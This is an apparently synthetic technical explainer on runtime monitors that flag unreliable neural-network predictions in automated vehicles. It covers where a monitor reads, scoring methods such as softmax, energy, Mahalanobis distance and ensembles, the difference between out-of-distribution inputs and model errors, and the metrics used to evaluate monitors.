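# Monitoring several model scores at runtime to detect unreliable predictions in vehicles

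## What a runtime monitor does in a vehicle

An automated vehicle uses neural networks to turn camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the road, including where the lanes run, which objects are nearby and what colour the traffic light is. The networks make mistakes, and a wrong output usually looks just like a right one. A runtime monitor runs beside a network while the vehicle drives and accepts or rejects each prediction based on one or more scores, which are numbers that tend to be higher when the prediction is wrong.

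Safety engineers used monitors long before neural networks. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of an industrial robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. No such rule works for a pedestrian in a camera image, because a laser range can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and raw pixel values mean little until a network has interpreted them. The monitor therefore has to watch the network, even though nobody wrote the network's behaviour down as rules that a monitor could check.

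### One frame, from camera to brakes

Suppose the front camera records a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception takes the camera frame and other sensor data and produces a list of objects, typically each with a box around it, a label ("pedestrian") and a confidence between 0 and 1. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

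Each module uses the previous module's output, so an early error can affect every later step. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. A missed object is worse in one respect, because the planner receives no indication that anything is missing. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) calls this kind of failure silent. If perception draws no box around a pedestrian, for example, prediction has no object to forecast and the planner treats the lane as free.

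Many newer systems no longer expose the separate steps of this chain. In an end-to-end design, one network maps sensor input directly to driving commands or a planned path. Tesla's Full Self-Driving moved to a single network with version 12 in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. This design removes some convenient places to put a monitor, since there may be no list of objects to inspect. Some developers have deliberately kept such places. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained model that still produces explicit objects and road elements, partly so that the company can validate them while the car drives. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a separate, safety-certified perception and planning system.

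### Where the monitor can read

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they check the network's input, internal values or outputs. Ferreira and colleagues add monitors that use signals from other sensors.

An input monitor checks the image before the network processes it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a system that finds runways during aircraft landing. It computes four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects any image with a property outside the usual range in the training data. Checks like this are good at catching sensor defects and bad light, but they don't take the particular network into account, so they also reject odd-looking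 images that the network would have handled correctly.

Internal values are the numbers a network's layers pass to one another. TRIM, the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built for a lidar-based object detector, reduces these values to simple statistics such as the mean and the maximum, and feeds them to a small second network trained to predict missed objects. Internal values contain plenty of information, but the monitor's designer has to choose which layer to use, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on which layer suits which task.

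A model's outputs take the least effort to read. Besides the confidence, a monitor can check whether a box has a plausible size for its place in the image, or whether an object appears and disappears between frames. An end-to-end model outputs a planned path. Vision-language-action models take in images and text and produce a path with a written explanation of it, so a monitor can also check whether the two match. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 such pairs from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. They judged a third of the explanations unreliable, mostly because the text did not match the scene. Among the 100 reliable ones, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre in 26 cases, and 27% of those mismatched paths were unsafe, against 3% of the matching ones. A mismatch is therefore a useful score, although their automated monitors for detecting it often raised false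 alarms.

A monitor can check camera-based predictions using other sensors that do not share the camera's weaknesses. Ferreira and colleagues describe one monitor that checks a camera network's labelling of the scene against lidar points, and another that uses a second camera to find objects the first one missed. This works for geometric questions. Lidar can show that something stands in the road, but reading the colour of a traffic light requires a camera, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) notes.

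*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) found that, for two driving models, monitors that read the model's outputs detected failures better than monitors that read its internal values. It compared them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). For VAD, an end-to-end planner, a failure was an average path error above 2 metres. A monitor that read internal values reached 0.868, while one that read only the vehicle's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the internal values to the second monitor brought no statistically clear improvement. For LaneSegNet, which draws lane maps, the monitor reached 0.780 with internal values and 0.825 with outputs.

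### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

The obvious monitor would reject predictions with low confidence. For this to work well, about 70 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 70% should be right. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) uses this as its standard of reliable confidence and notes that models tend to be overconfident. Part of the cause is how classifiers compute confidence. The last step, called softmax, rescales the network's raw outputs so that they are positive and add up to one. Ferreira and colleagues point out that this normalisation does not turn the result into a probability of being right. A network can assign high confidence to a completely wrong label when an object is of a kind that was absent from the training data.

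A detector's confidence score is even less trustworthy in bad weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured the gap between confidence and actual correctness for several detectors and found that confidence became less reliable outside the training conditions, particularly in low visibility. Lightweight one-stage detectors were less affected than two-stage and transformer-based ones. Engineers can correct the confidence scores afterwards, but this does not recover the information hidden by fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment on foggy street scenes in which such a correction improved the confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less well.

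A detector assigns confidence to the boxes it draws, so an object it misses, such as a pedestrian behind a van, may have no confidence score. Yatbaz and colleagues counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed any road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car. They then took the highest confidence in each frame and treated a lower value as a sign of failure. This gave an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. They suggest this is probably because failures happen in crowded scenes, which nearly always contain some object that the detector finds with high confidence. A single-frame monitor trained on the detector's internal values reached an AUROC of 0.686.

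Differences between the tests may explain why this result seems to conflict with Advani and colleagues' finding that outputs beat internal values. The LaneSegNet test measured errors only on lanes that the network had drawn and that matched a real one, so missed lanes did not count. VAD always outputs a path, so its test had no missing outputs. The TRIM experiment also used only one confidence score per frame, which captures much less of the output than what Advani and colleagues used. Using more of the output might also reveal missed objects, but neither experiment settles this.

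All of these scores are indirect evidence of errors, because a vehicle cannot compare its detections with the correct answers as it drives. Yatbaz and colleagues needed boxes that annotators had drawn on recorded data to establish that a detector had missed a pedestrian. A monitor can learn from such labelled recordings beforehand, but nobody draws the boxes during a drive. In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead run a detector on several altered copies of the same image and measure how well the boxes overlap. Disagreement between the copies is a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the detections are correct, since a detector can miss the same pedestrian in every copy.

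### Score, threshold, decision, response

Discussions of alarms can easily confuse the score, the threshold, the decision and the response. The score is the number that the monitor reads, say 0.83 for the current frame. The threshold is the value above which the monitor rejects a prediction, say 0.70, so the decision in this example is to reject. The response is what the vehicle does after that decision, which is a separate design choice. The same decision could lead the vehicle to discard one detection, slow down, alert the driver, or pull over and stop.

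Responses have risks of their own. Discarding a detection removes a ghost object but doesn't help with a missed pedestrian, for whom there is no detection. Ferreira and colleagues report that systems relying on cameras often fall back on returning control to a human driver or on emergency braking. Returning control is hazardous when there is little time to react, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. Switching to a backup sensor or a simpler controller avoids both problems where one exists, but a simple controller that works without a neural network for perception is hard to build. Most studies of monitors cover the monitor's decision but don't specify the response.

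Waymo has deployed a version of the whole arrangement on public roads. In a 2026 account, Waymo describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The account gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes or how often it does so unnecessarily.

### Counting good and bad alarms

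In an invented example, a model processes 10,000 frames and is wrong on 200 of them. A monitor that uses one score rejects 60% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Model wrong (200 frames) | Model right (9,800 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor rejects** | 120 failures caught | 490 false alarms |
| **Monitor accepts** | 80 failures missed | 9,310 correct predictions accepted |

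The detection rate is the share of failures that the monitor rejects, 120 out of 200. The false alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that it rejects, 490 out of 9,800. Neither rate accounts for how many more correct predictions there are than failures. Only 120 of the 610 alarms, about one in five, are for failures. At ten frames per second, the example lasts under 17 minutes, with a false alarm every two seconds on average.

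Three further measures divide by all 10,000 frames instead. They come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Safety gain is the share of all inputs that are failures the monitor rejects, here 0.012. Residual hazard is the share that are failures it accepts, 0.008. Availability cost is the share that are correct predictions it rejects, 0.049. If *w* is the share of inputs on which the model is wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

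- safety gain = *w* × *d*
- residual hazard = *w* × (1 − *d*)
- availability cost = (1 − *w*) × *f*

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to *w*, the hazard of the model without a monitor (0.02 here). The formulas also show that how likely an alarm is to be correct depends on the model as much as on the monitor. If the model were wrong on 2,000 frames, the same monitor would catch 1,200 failures and raise 400 false alarms, so three in four alarms would be correct.

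Measured results are mostly worse than those in the example. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. A monitor using the detector's internal values had a safety gain of 0.040, a residual hazard of 0.162 and an availability cost of 0.066, or a detection rate of about 20% and a false alarm rate of about 8%. The check on image properties caught about as many failures but had an availability cost of 0.150. In driving, the best version of TRIM had to reject 24% of the correct frames to catch half of the failures, and 76% to catch 95%. Missed objects are hard for a monitor to catch, and a false alarm rate of 5% at a detection rate of 60% would be a very good result for them.

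Counting frames also treats every failure as equally serious. Guerin and colleagues object that misreading a stop sign as a speed limit is far worse than misreading a limit of 30 as 20. Their full definitions compare what happens to the vehicle afterwards with and without the monitor. The shares above are the simplest special case of those definitions.

Frame-level scores and driving outcomes diverged widely in a simulator test where a pedestrian walked out between parked cars and the monitor's alarm triggered an immediate stop. The monitor checked the contrast of the image and the consistency of the bounding boxes from frame to frame. Over 53 runs with various image faults, the frame counts were good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of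 those accidents. It also cut the time the car spent moving by 80%, because each run ended at the first stop, so a single early false alarm eliminated the rest of the drive.

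## What the monitor is meant to detect

A detection rate means little until the designer has decided which inputs the monitor should reject. Researchers use three definitions: conditions outside the system's specification, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs on which the model is wrong. Papers often don't distinguish between them, but a monitor that is perfect by one definition can be poor by another.

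### Three definitions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions that engineers specify in advance, such as dry motorways in daylight. For runway detection, Dario and colleagues require clear daylight without fog or rain, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within a set range of positions and angles. A monitor can check the position and angles from GPS and motion sensors, without using the image.

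An out-of-distribution (OOD) input does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes semantic shift, where the content is new (such as an animal that no training label covers), from covariate shift, where familiar content looks different (such as a pedestrian seen through a dirty lens). Most OOD research deals with semantic shift.

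Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, gave the name out-of-model-scope (OMS) to inputs on which the model is wrong. If *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the right answer, the model's scope is the set of inputs for which *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*), and everything else is OMS. Retraining the network changes its scope, even if the ODD and the training data stay the same. (The term has a second use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the model's output relies.)

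Dario and colleagues draw the operational design domain (ODD), the training distribution and the model's scope as regions in the space of possible images. The training distribution and the scope partly overlap, and both lie inside the ODD. A monitor then looks for three kinds of image: those outside the ODD, those inside the ODD but unlike the training data, and those that resemble the training data but still make the model fail. The nesting is partly a convention. The training distribution lies inside the ODD because they removed the training images that didn't meet it, which left 7,868 of the 12,212 in their runway dataset. The scope lies inside it because they leave out cases where the model is right outside the ODD, since such images should never reach the model.

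The names of monitoring methods don't reliably match these definitions. Many "OOD detectors" use the network's internal values or outputs, which can be unusual either because the input is unusual or because the network processes an ordinary input incorrectly. Dario and colleagues therefore class these detectors as OMS monitors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) instead calls for detectors that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

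### Three hard cases

| Input | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Is the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange-looking truck, correctly detected | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary pedestrian, missed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fog that the ODD excludes, everything detected | No | Probably not | Yes |

A perfect OOD detector rejects the truck and accepts the frame with the missed pedestrian. A perfect error detector does the opposite.

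Real OOD detectors do make the mistake in the truck example. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors, each set to reject 75% of photographs of new classes. All seven rejected correctly classified images significantly more often when the images had an altered appearance than when they looked normal.

The pedestrian is the more dangerous case because the input is not unusual, so a better measure of unusualness would not help. Networks make such errors even on their training data. One image classifier that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

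The runway model was still right on 71% of images in the heaviest simulated fog. An error detector should accept those correct predictions, but an ODD monitor should reject all the images if such fog is outside the ODD. The ODD marks the conditions for which engineers have specified the system, and correct predictions outside it don't extend that specification. Leaving the ODD is a reason to hand over control or stop until the fog clears, whereas a single doubtful detection may only be a reason to slow down.

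### The case for counting errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. OOD detection is only a proxy for this, and it assumes that a network has learned what its training data contained. Researchers don't need the proxy when they test a monitor, because their test data is labelled. They can run the model and count how many of its errors the monitor rejected.

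They also object that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. As they brightened a set of test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. If the first step makes the images OOD, a perfect detector rejects all of them, including the 80% or so that the classifier gets right, and no later step is an obvious boundary either. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) lists studies that treat all images with altered appearance as ordinary, others that treat them all as OOD, and some that use a particular model's predictions to decide.

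In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tried defining in-distribution data by network performance. They took three networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the mostly German Cityscapes dataset, and rejected pixels whose outputs were far from typical for the predicted class. A dataset counted as in-distribution for a network if some rejection threshold kept at least half of the pixels with a risk of at most 15%, where risk is one minus the overlap between predicted and true regions. New Cityscapes images met this criterion for all three networks. BDD100K, from the United States and Israel, and A2D2, from south-eastern Germany, met it for none, partly because of differences in cameras and labelling. Validation images from KITTI-360, recorded in Karlsruhe, met it for two of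 the three networks.

So the same recordings were in-distribution for two networks and OOD for another. Defined this way, OOD depends on the model, just as OMS does. It also describes a whole dataset, so it can't determine how a monitor should handle a single frame.

To test how misleading the proxy is, Guérin and colleagues combined two network architectures with 27 OOD datasets, giving 54 scenarios. The ordinary images came from three standard sets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which shows house numbers). The OOD datasets were divided equally between new classes, images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to fool the network.

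A simulated perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector used the known labels to reject every OOD image and accept every ordinary one. With new classes, which the model cannot classify correctly, the detector's median detection rate for errors was still below 93%. With altered and adversarial images, it caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

The 93% depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a model is wrong on 6% of ordinary images, and a test contains 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 images of new classes. The perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. With only 100 images of new classes, it catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. If a vehicle rarely meets objects of new classes, OOD detection could miss a much larger share of the model's errors than in these experiments.

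Guérin and colleagues then compared six existing monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, and the rankings depended on whether the target was errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that accepts an input only if the network's internal values fall within ranges found in training, clearly had the highest detection rate for errors, but not for OOD images. Fitting a simple version of it only to training images that the network had classified correctly raised its average detection rate for errors from 75% to 77%, while about 68% of its rejections were real errors either way. The gain is small, but someone aiming to detect OOD images would have no reason to try this, because a misclassified training image is still in-distribution. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also uses error detection as the target.

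### Caution when the model happens to be right

If only errors count as unreliable predictions, a lucky guess counts as reliable. It is also hard to judge whether a prediction is correct when the right answer is doubtful. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that some changes to an image leave the task without a clear answer, and argues that a system should discard its predictions in such cases. Guérin and colleagues met the same difficulty with their brightened photographs, and ask whether one washed-out picture of a dog should still count as a dog.

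Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, call rejecting unusual images a precautionary principle. They accept the resulting false alarms because badly corrupted images are rare in practice. This is reasonable for an occasional sensor fault but less convincing for weather. Fog can last a whole journey, and in the heaviest simulated fog, their check on image properties rejected 94% of the model's correct predictions.

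An OOD alarm can also be useful after the drive. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), an alarm can prompt engineers to retrain the model and revise the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe), including its ODD, so the strange truck may be worth recording even if the car shouldn't brake for it.

A designer can follow most of what Guérin and colleagues propose and still be cautious about unusual inputs. They want unusual images in the test data, and object only to grading a monitor on whether it recognises them as unusual. The designer can measure a monitor by the errors it catches and also have it reject unusual inputs, provided that the correct predictions lost this way count towards the availability cost.

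### Turning failure into a label

A classifier is wrong when its predicted class doesn't match the true one. Predicted bounding boxes and paths, however, are almost never exactly right, so researchers have to choose how much error counts as a failure.

| Failure label | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Predicted and true class | How serious the confusion is |
| Box overlap below 0.7 | Predicted and true box | Whether the object is in the vehicle's way |
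| Mean path error above 2 metres | Planned path and a human driver's path | Whether the planned path was also safe |
| Collision within 3 seconds | Time of the frame and time of the collision | Near misses, and which component failed |

Box overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Most applications require an overlap of 0.5, but Dario and colleagues chose 0.7 because landing needs accurate positions. If a predicted box has the right size but sits a fifth of its width to one side, the overlap is 0.67, which passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.7. They also count an image as a failure if it has one missed or spurious box. That suits images with a single runway, but on a crowded street, missing one distant parked car would fail the whole frame.

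There is no single correct path for a planner to choose. Advani and colleagues compared VAD's path with the human driver's at six points over three seconds and averaged the distances. If a planner brakes slightly earlier than the human, this average can exceed 2 metres without any danger. At three seconds, 79% of the planned positions were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human's, but only 32% were more than a metre to the side.

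The choice of label changed both how many frames counted as failures and how well a monitor could predict them. When failure meant a collision or a path error above 2 metres relative to a human driver, 31% of frames were failures, and the monitor based on VAD's outputs reached an AUROC of 0.900. When failure meant passing within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, 13% of frames were failures, and the same type of monitor reached only 0.703.

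*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) labels a simulated frame unsafe if the car collides within the next three seconds, the upper end of the range that earlier studies considered useful for preventive action. This rule made 3.8% of test frames unsafe in a highway scenario and 15.3% at an intersection. In the highway scenario, the monitor's median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision, when frames were still labelled safe. A useful early warning can therefore count as a false alarm. The label also covers the whole driving system, so a collision that another driver causes counts as a failure even if every network output was right.

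### Errors that do not affect the plan

The monitor in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) is meant to raise an alarm only when a wrong forecast is dangerous for the vehicle. For example, the network might forecast that a car in the next lane will go straight. The monitor should raise an alarm if the car instead turns into the vehicle's lane, but not if it turns away. The forecast is equally wrong in both cases, but when the car turns away, the vehicle has more room than predicted and braking would only add risk.

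The forecasting network predicts many possible futures, and the planner gives each a cost, which is higher when the situation is less safe. As events unfold, the monitor calculates the cost of what actually happens and raises an alarm if it ranks among the highest predicted costs, for example in the top 5%. The monitor therefore reacts only after a forecast has started to go wrong.

Farid and colleagues inspected 2,568 forecast periods from the nuPlan driving dataset by eye and judged that only 3.5% contained a harmful error. Their cost-based monitor reached an AUROC of 0.946 on these labels, compared with 0.693 for a monitor that flagged any movement the network had considered unlikely. On recordings of collision-free human driving, the monitor for unlikely movements flagged 58.5% of the periods, while versions of the cost-based monitor flagged about 5% to 6%. A version designed to miss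 at most 5% of anomalies missed 13.9% of the harmful errors, because its guarantee applied to the top 5% of costs rather than to the errors people had judged harmful.

Large errors and harmful errors are often different errors. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, ran 96 simulated driving scenes and selected the 20 with the largest forecast errors and the 20 with the highest regret. Only 35% of the scenes in the two selections overlapped. Regret measures how much worse the vehicle's action was than the best one available in hindsight:

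regret = (highest probability of any action) − (probability of the action taken)

Both probabilities come from the planner's own preferences, given what the other road users actually did. Wrongly predicting that parked cars will turn may have no effect, but wrongly predicting that a stopped truck will move off can lead to a collision. Regret depends on what the other road users do after the prediction, so it can label recorded failures but can't be used as a score when the prediction is made.

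Methods for deciding which errors matter can fail on unfamiliar data. When Nakamura and colleagues applied the cost-based method of Farid and colleagues to their scenes, it flagged every scene. They suspect that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from those in the training data that the predicted costs were very inaccurate. Their own regret estimates can also be poor on extremely unusual data when the planner is a generative network, and they suggest adding an OOD detector for such data.

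## The scores a monitor can read

Every score a monitor can read leaves some failures undetected, however the designer defines failure. Researchers developed most of these scores before 2025 for image classifiers, where they are easiest to define. In the formulas below, a higher value always indicates a more suspect prediction, so some signs are the reverse of those in the original papers.

Many of the scores come from a classifier's last two steps. The network first condenses the image into a feature vector *z*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then multiplies *z* by a set of learned weights for each class to get one raw output per class, called a logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

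### Top probability and energy

If the logits are ℓ₁ to ℓ_K, softmax gives class *c* the probability exp(ℓ_c) / [exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_K)]. The oldest score uses only the highest of these probabilities:

softmax score = 1 − (highest class probability)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that a monitor can use a classifier's probabilities to rank its predictions even when those probabilities are far too high to be accurate. A classifier of small photographs gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%, but its correct answers usually had higher probabilities, and the score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average probability of 91%, but the score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90.

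Energy keeps some information that softmax discards:

energy = −log[exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_K)]

If a model outputs the logits (2, 0, 0), their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39. The highest probability is 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.787, and the energy is −log 9.39 = −2.24. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, so the probability stays at 0.787, but the energy falls by 10.

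| Logits | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | −2.24 |
| (12, 10, 10) | 0.787 | −12.24 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.333 | −11.10 |
| (11.1, 0, 0) | 1.000 | −11.10 |

The softmax score can't separate the first two inputs. The energy score can, and it makes the first more suspicious because none of its logits is large, which suggests that the image contains few of the features the network learned for any class. The softmax score does separate the third input, a three-way tie, from the fourth, a clear decision, but their energies are equal. An unfamiliar object is more likely to resemble the first row, and a familiar but ambiguous one the third.

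Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced energy as a score for unfamiliar images. In one of their examples, a photograph of a familiar kind and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The two scores are linked by a simple identity:

log(highest probability) = energy + largest logit

Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax score also accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones, and energy accepted 33%. The average AUROC differed much less, at 0.909 for softmax and 0.919 for energy, and energy had the lower AUROC on two of the six test sets.

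Both scores take almost no extra computation, since the network already computes the logits. Neither flags an unfamiliar input if its logits are confident. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) explain this geometrically in *CORE*. The logit for a class depends only on the part of *z* in the direction of that class's weights, so the rest of *z* may be very different from the training data without changing that logit.

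*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also objects that these scores flag ordinary but ambiguous images. This is a fault in a detector of unfamiliar images, but it can help a monitor catch wrong predictions, since a model is more likely to be wrong when two classes are nearly tied.

### Distance from the training data

A monitor can instead measure how far the whole feature vector lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance does this with averages:

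distance = the smallest value, over all classes *c*, of (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class *c*, and the matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies around those averages and how the features vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ makes a deviation of 3 count much more in a feature that normally varies by 1 than in one that normally varies by 10.

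The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from *z* to the *k*-th closest training vector, or the mean distance to the *k* closest. It doesn't require averaging the training vectors themselves. Yatbaz and colleagues used the second version for their lidar detector, summarising each frame as 3,200 statistics of the detector's internal values. They took the mean squared distance to the 50 closest training frames in which the detector missed no objects.

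A monitor that uses the Mahalanobis distance has to store one vector per class and one matrix. A nearest-neighbour monitor has to store training vectors and search them for every prediction, so its memory use and search time grow with the number of stored vectors.

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that plain Mahalanobis distance depends strongly on the length of the feature vector, so unfamiliar images with short vectors get scores typical of familiar ones. Rescaling every vector to the same length before measuring the distance removes most of this effect.

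Yang and colleagues compared these scores on five networks and two sets of familiar images. The last two networks, ViT and Swin, are transformers. Each figure is the average AUROC over eight sets of unfamiliar images.

| Score | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
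| Nearest neighbour | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 | 0.727 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.836 |

Energy's advantage over the softmax score disappears on the transformers. The nearest-neighbour and plain Mahalanobis distances vary far more between networks. Nearest neighbour has the best result of the five on ResNet-18 but does worse than guessing on ViT. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to hubness, in which a few training points in a high-dimensional space become the nearest neighbours of many others, so unfamiliar inputs appear close to the training data. A good result on one network therefore gives a designer little assurance that a distance will work on another. Mahalanobis++ has the highest mean of the five and the best result on every network except ResNet-18. However, these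 figures measure how well the scores detect unfamiliar images, not how well they detect the model's errors.

Even a well-behaved distance fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish the new input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, their feature vectors overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. In larger networks, restricting the distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image worsened detection of other kinds, and a designer doesn't know in advance which kind a vehicle will meet.

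### Range checks on internal values

A simpler check on internal values records the lowest value *a_i* and the highest value *b_i* that each one takes in training. In operation,

score = the number of values *z_i* that lie below *a_i* or above *b_i*

and the strictest monitor rejects a prediction if the score is above zero. Researchers call this a box check, because the ranges together form a box in feature space (unrelated to the boxes that a detector draws). The Outside-the-Box monitor works this way. It costs two comparisons per value, which is very little. Ferreira and colleagues describe an even more compact variant that records only whether each artificial neuron was active or not.

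A range check treats each value separately, so it can miss unusual combinations. Suppose two values both run from 0 to 1 in training but always rise and fall together. An input with the values 1 and 0 lies inside the box formed by these ranges, although nothing like it occurred in training. To reduce this empty space, designers sort the training vectors into groups and fit a smaller box to each group.

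Dario and colleagues built their runway monitor from grouped boxes, which they fitted only to the logits of correct runway detections. Under the heaviest simulated noise, the runway detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only about 6% of those failures. This is probably partly because the monitor checks the logits of detections, so it has nothing to check when noise prevents a detection. The simple test of brightness, saturation, entropy and edges rejected every image at this noise level, including the 18% on which the detector was right.

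### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training set, and a poor copy suggests that the input is unusual:

reconstruction error = average over all pixels of (original value − rebuilt value)²

This score doesn't involve the driving network. That makes the monitor easy to develop separately, but it gives no warning when the driving network fails on an ordinary image. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) measured the effect of this limitation using a lane-keeping network in a driving simulator. A failure meant leaving the track, and a monitor had to raise an alarm in the last one to three seconds before it. An existing autoencoder monitor, trained on sunny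 drives, caught 95% of failures in extreme weather and darkness. When the weather was sunny and the failures were caused by a badly trained driving network, it caught 57%, and only 41% three seconds before the failure.

Averaging over pixels also hides errors on small objects. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels tall covers about 0.05% of a full-HD image, so even a very poor copy of that pedestrian barely changes the average.

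The autoencoder took 12.8 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor. That is fast enough for one camera, but slower than running five copies of the small driving network.

### Disagreement between networks

Those five copies form an ensemble. Its members have the same design and training data but start training from different random values, so they agree where the data settled the answer and may differ where it did not. For *N* networks that each predict a number such as a steering angle *y_n*, with average ȳ, the score is the variance:

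disagreement = [(*y*₁ − ȳ)² + … + (*y_N* − ȳ)²] / *N*

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network. It runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and computes the variance of the predictions.

Grewal and colleagues compared both methods with the autoencoder across 265 failures. The figures below are averages over two levels of bad weather and the badly trained networks.

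| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were right | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Autoencoder | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

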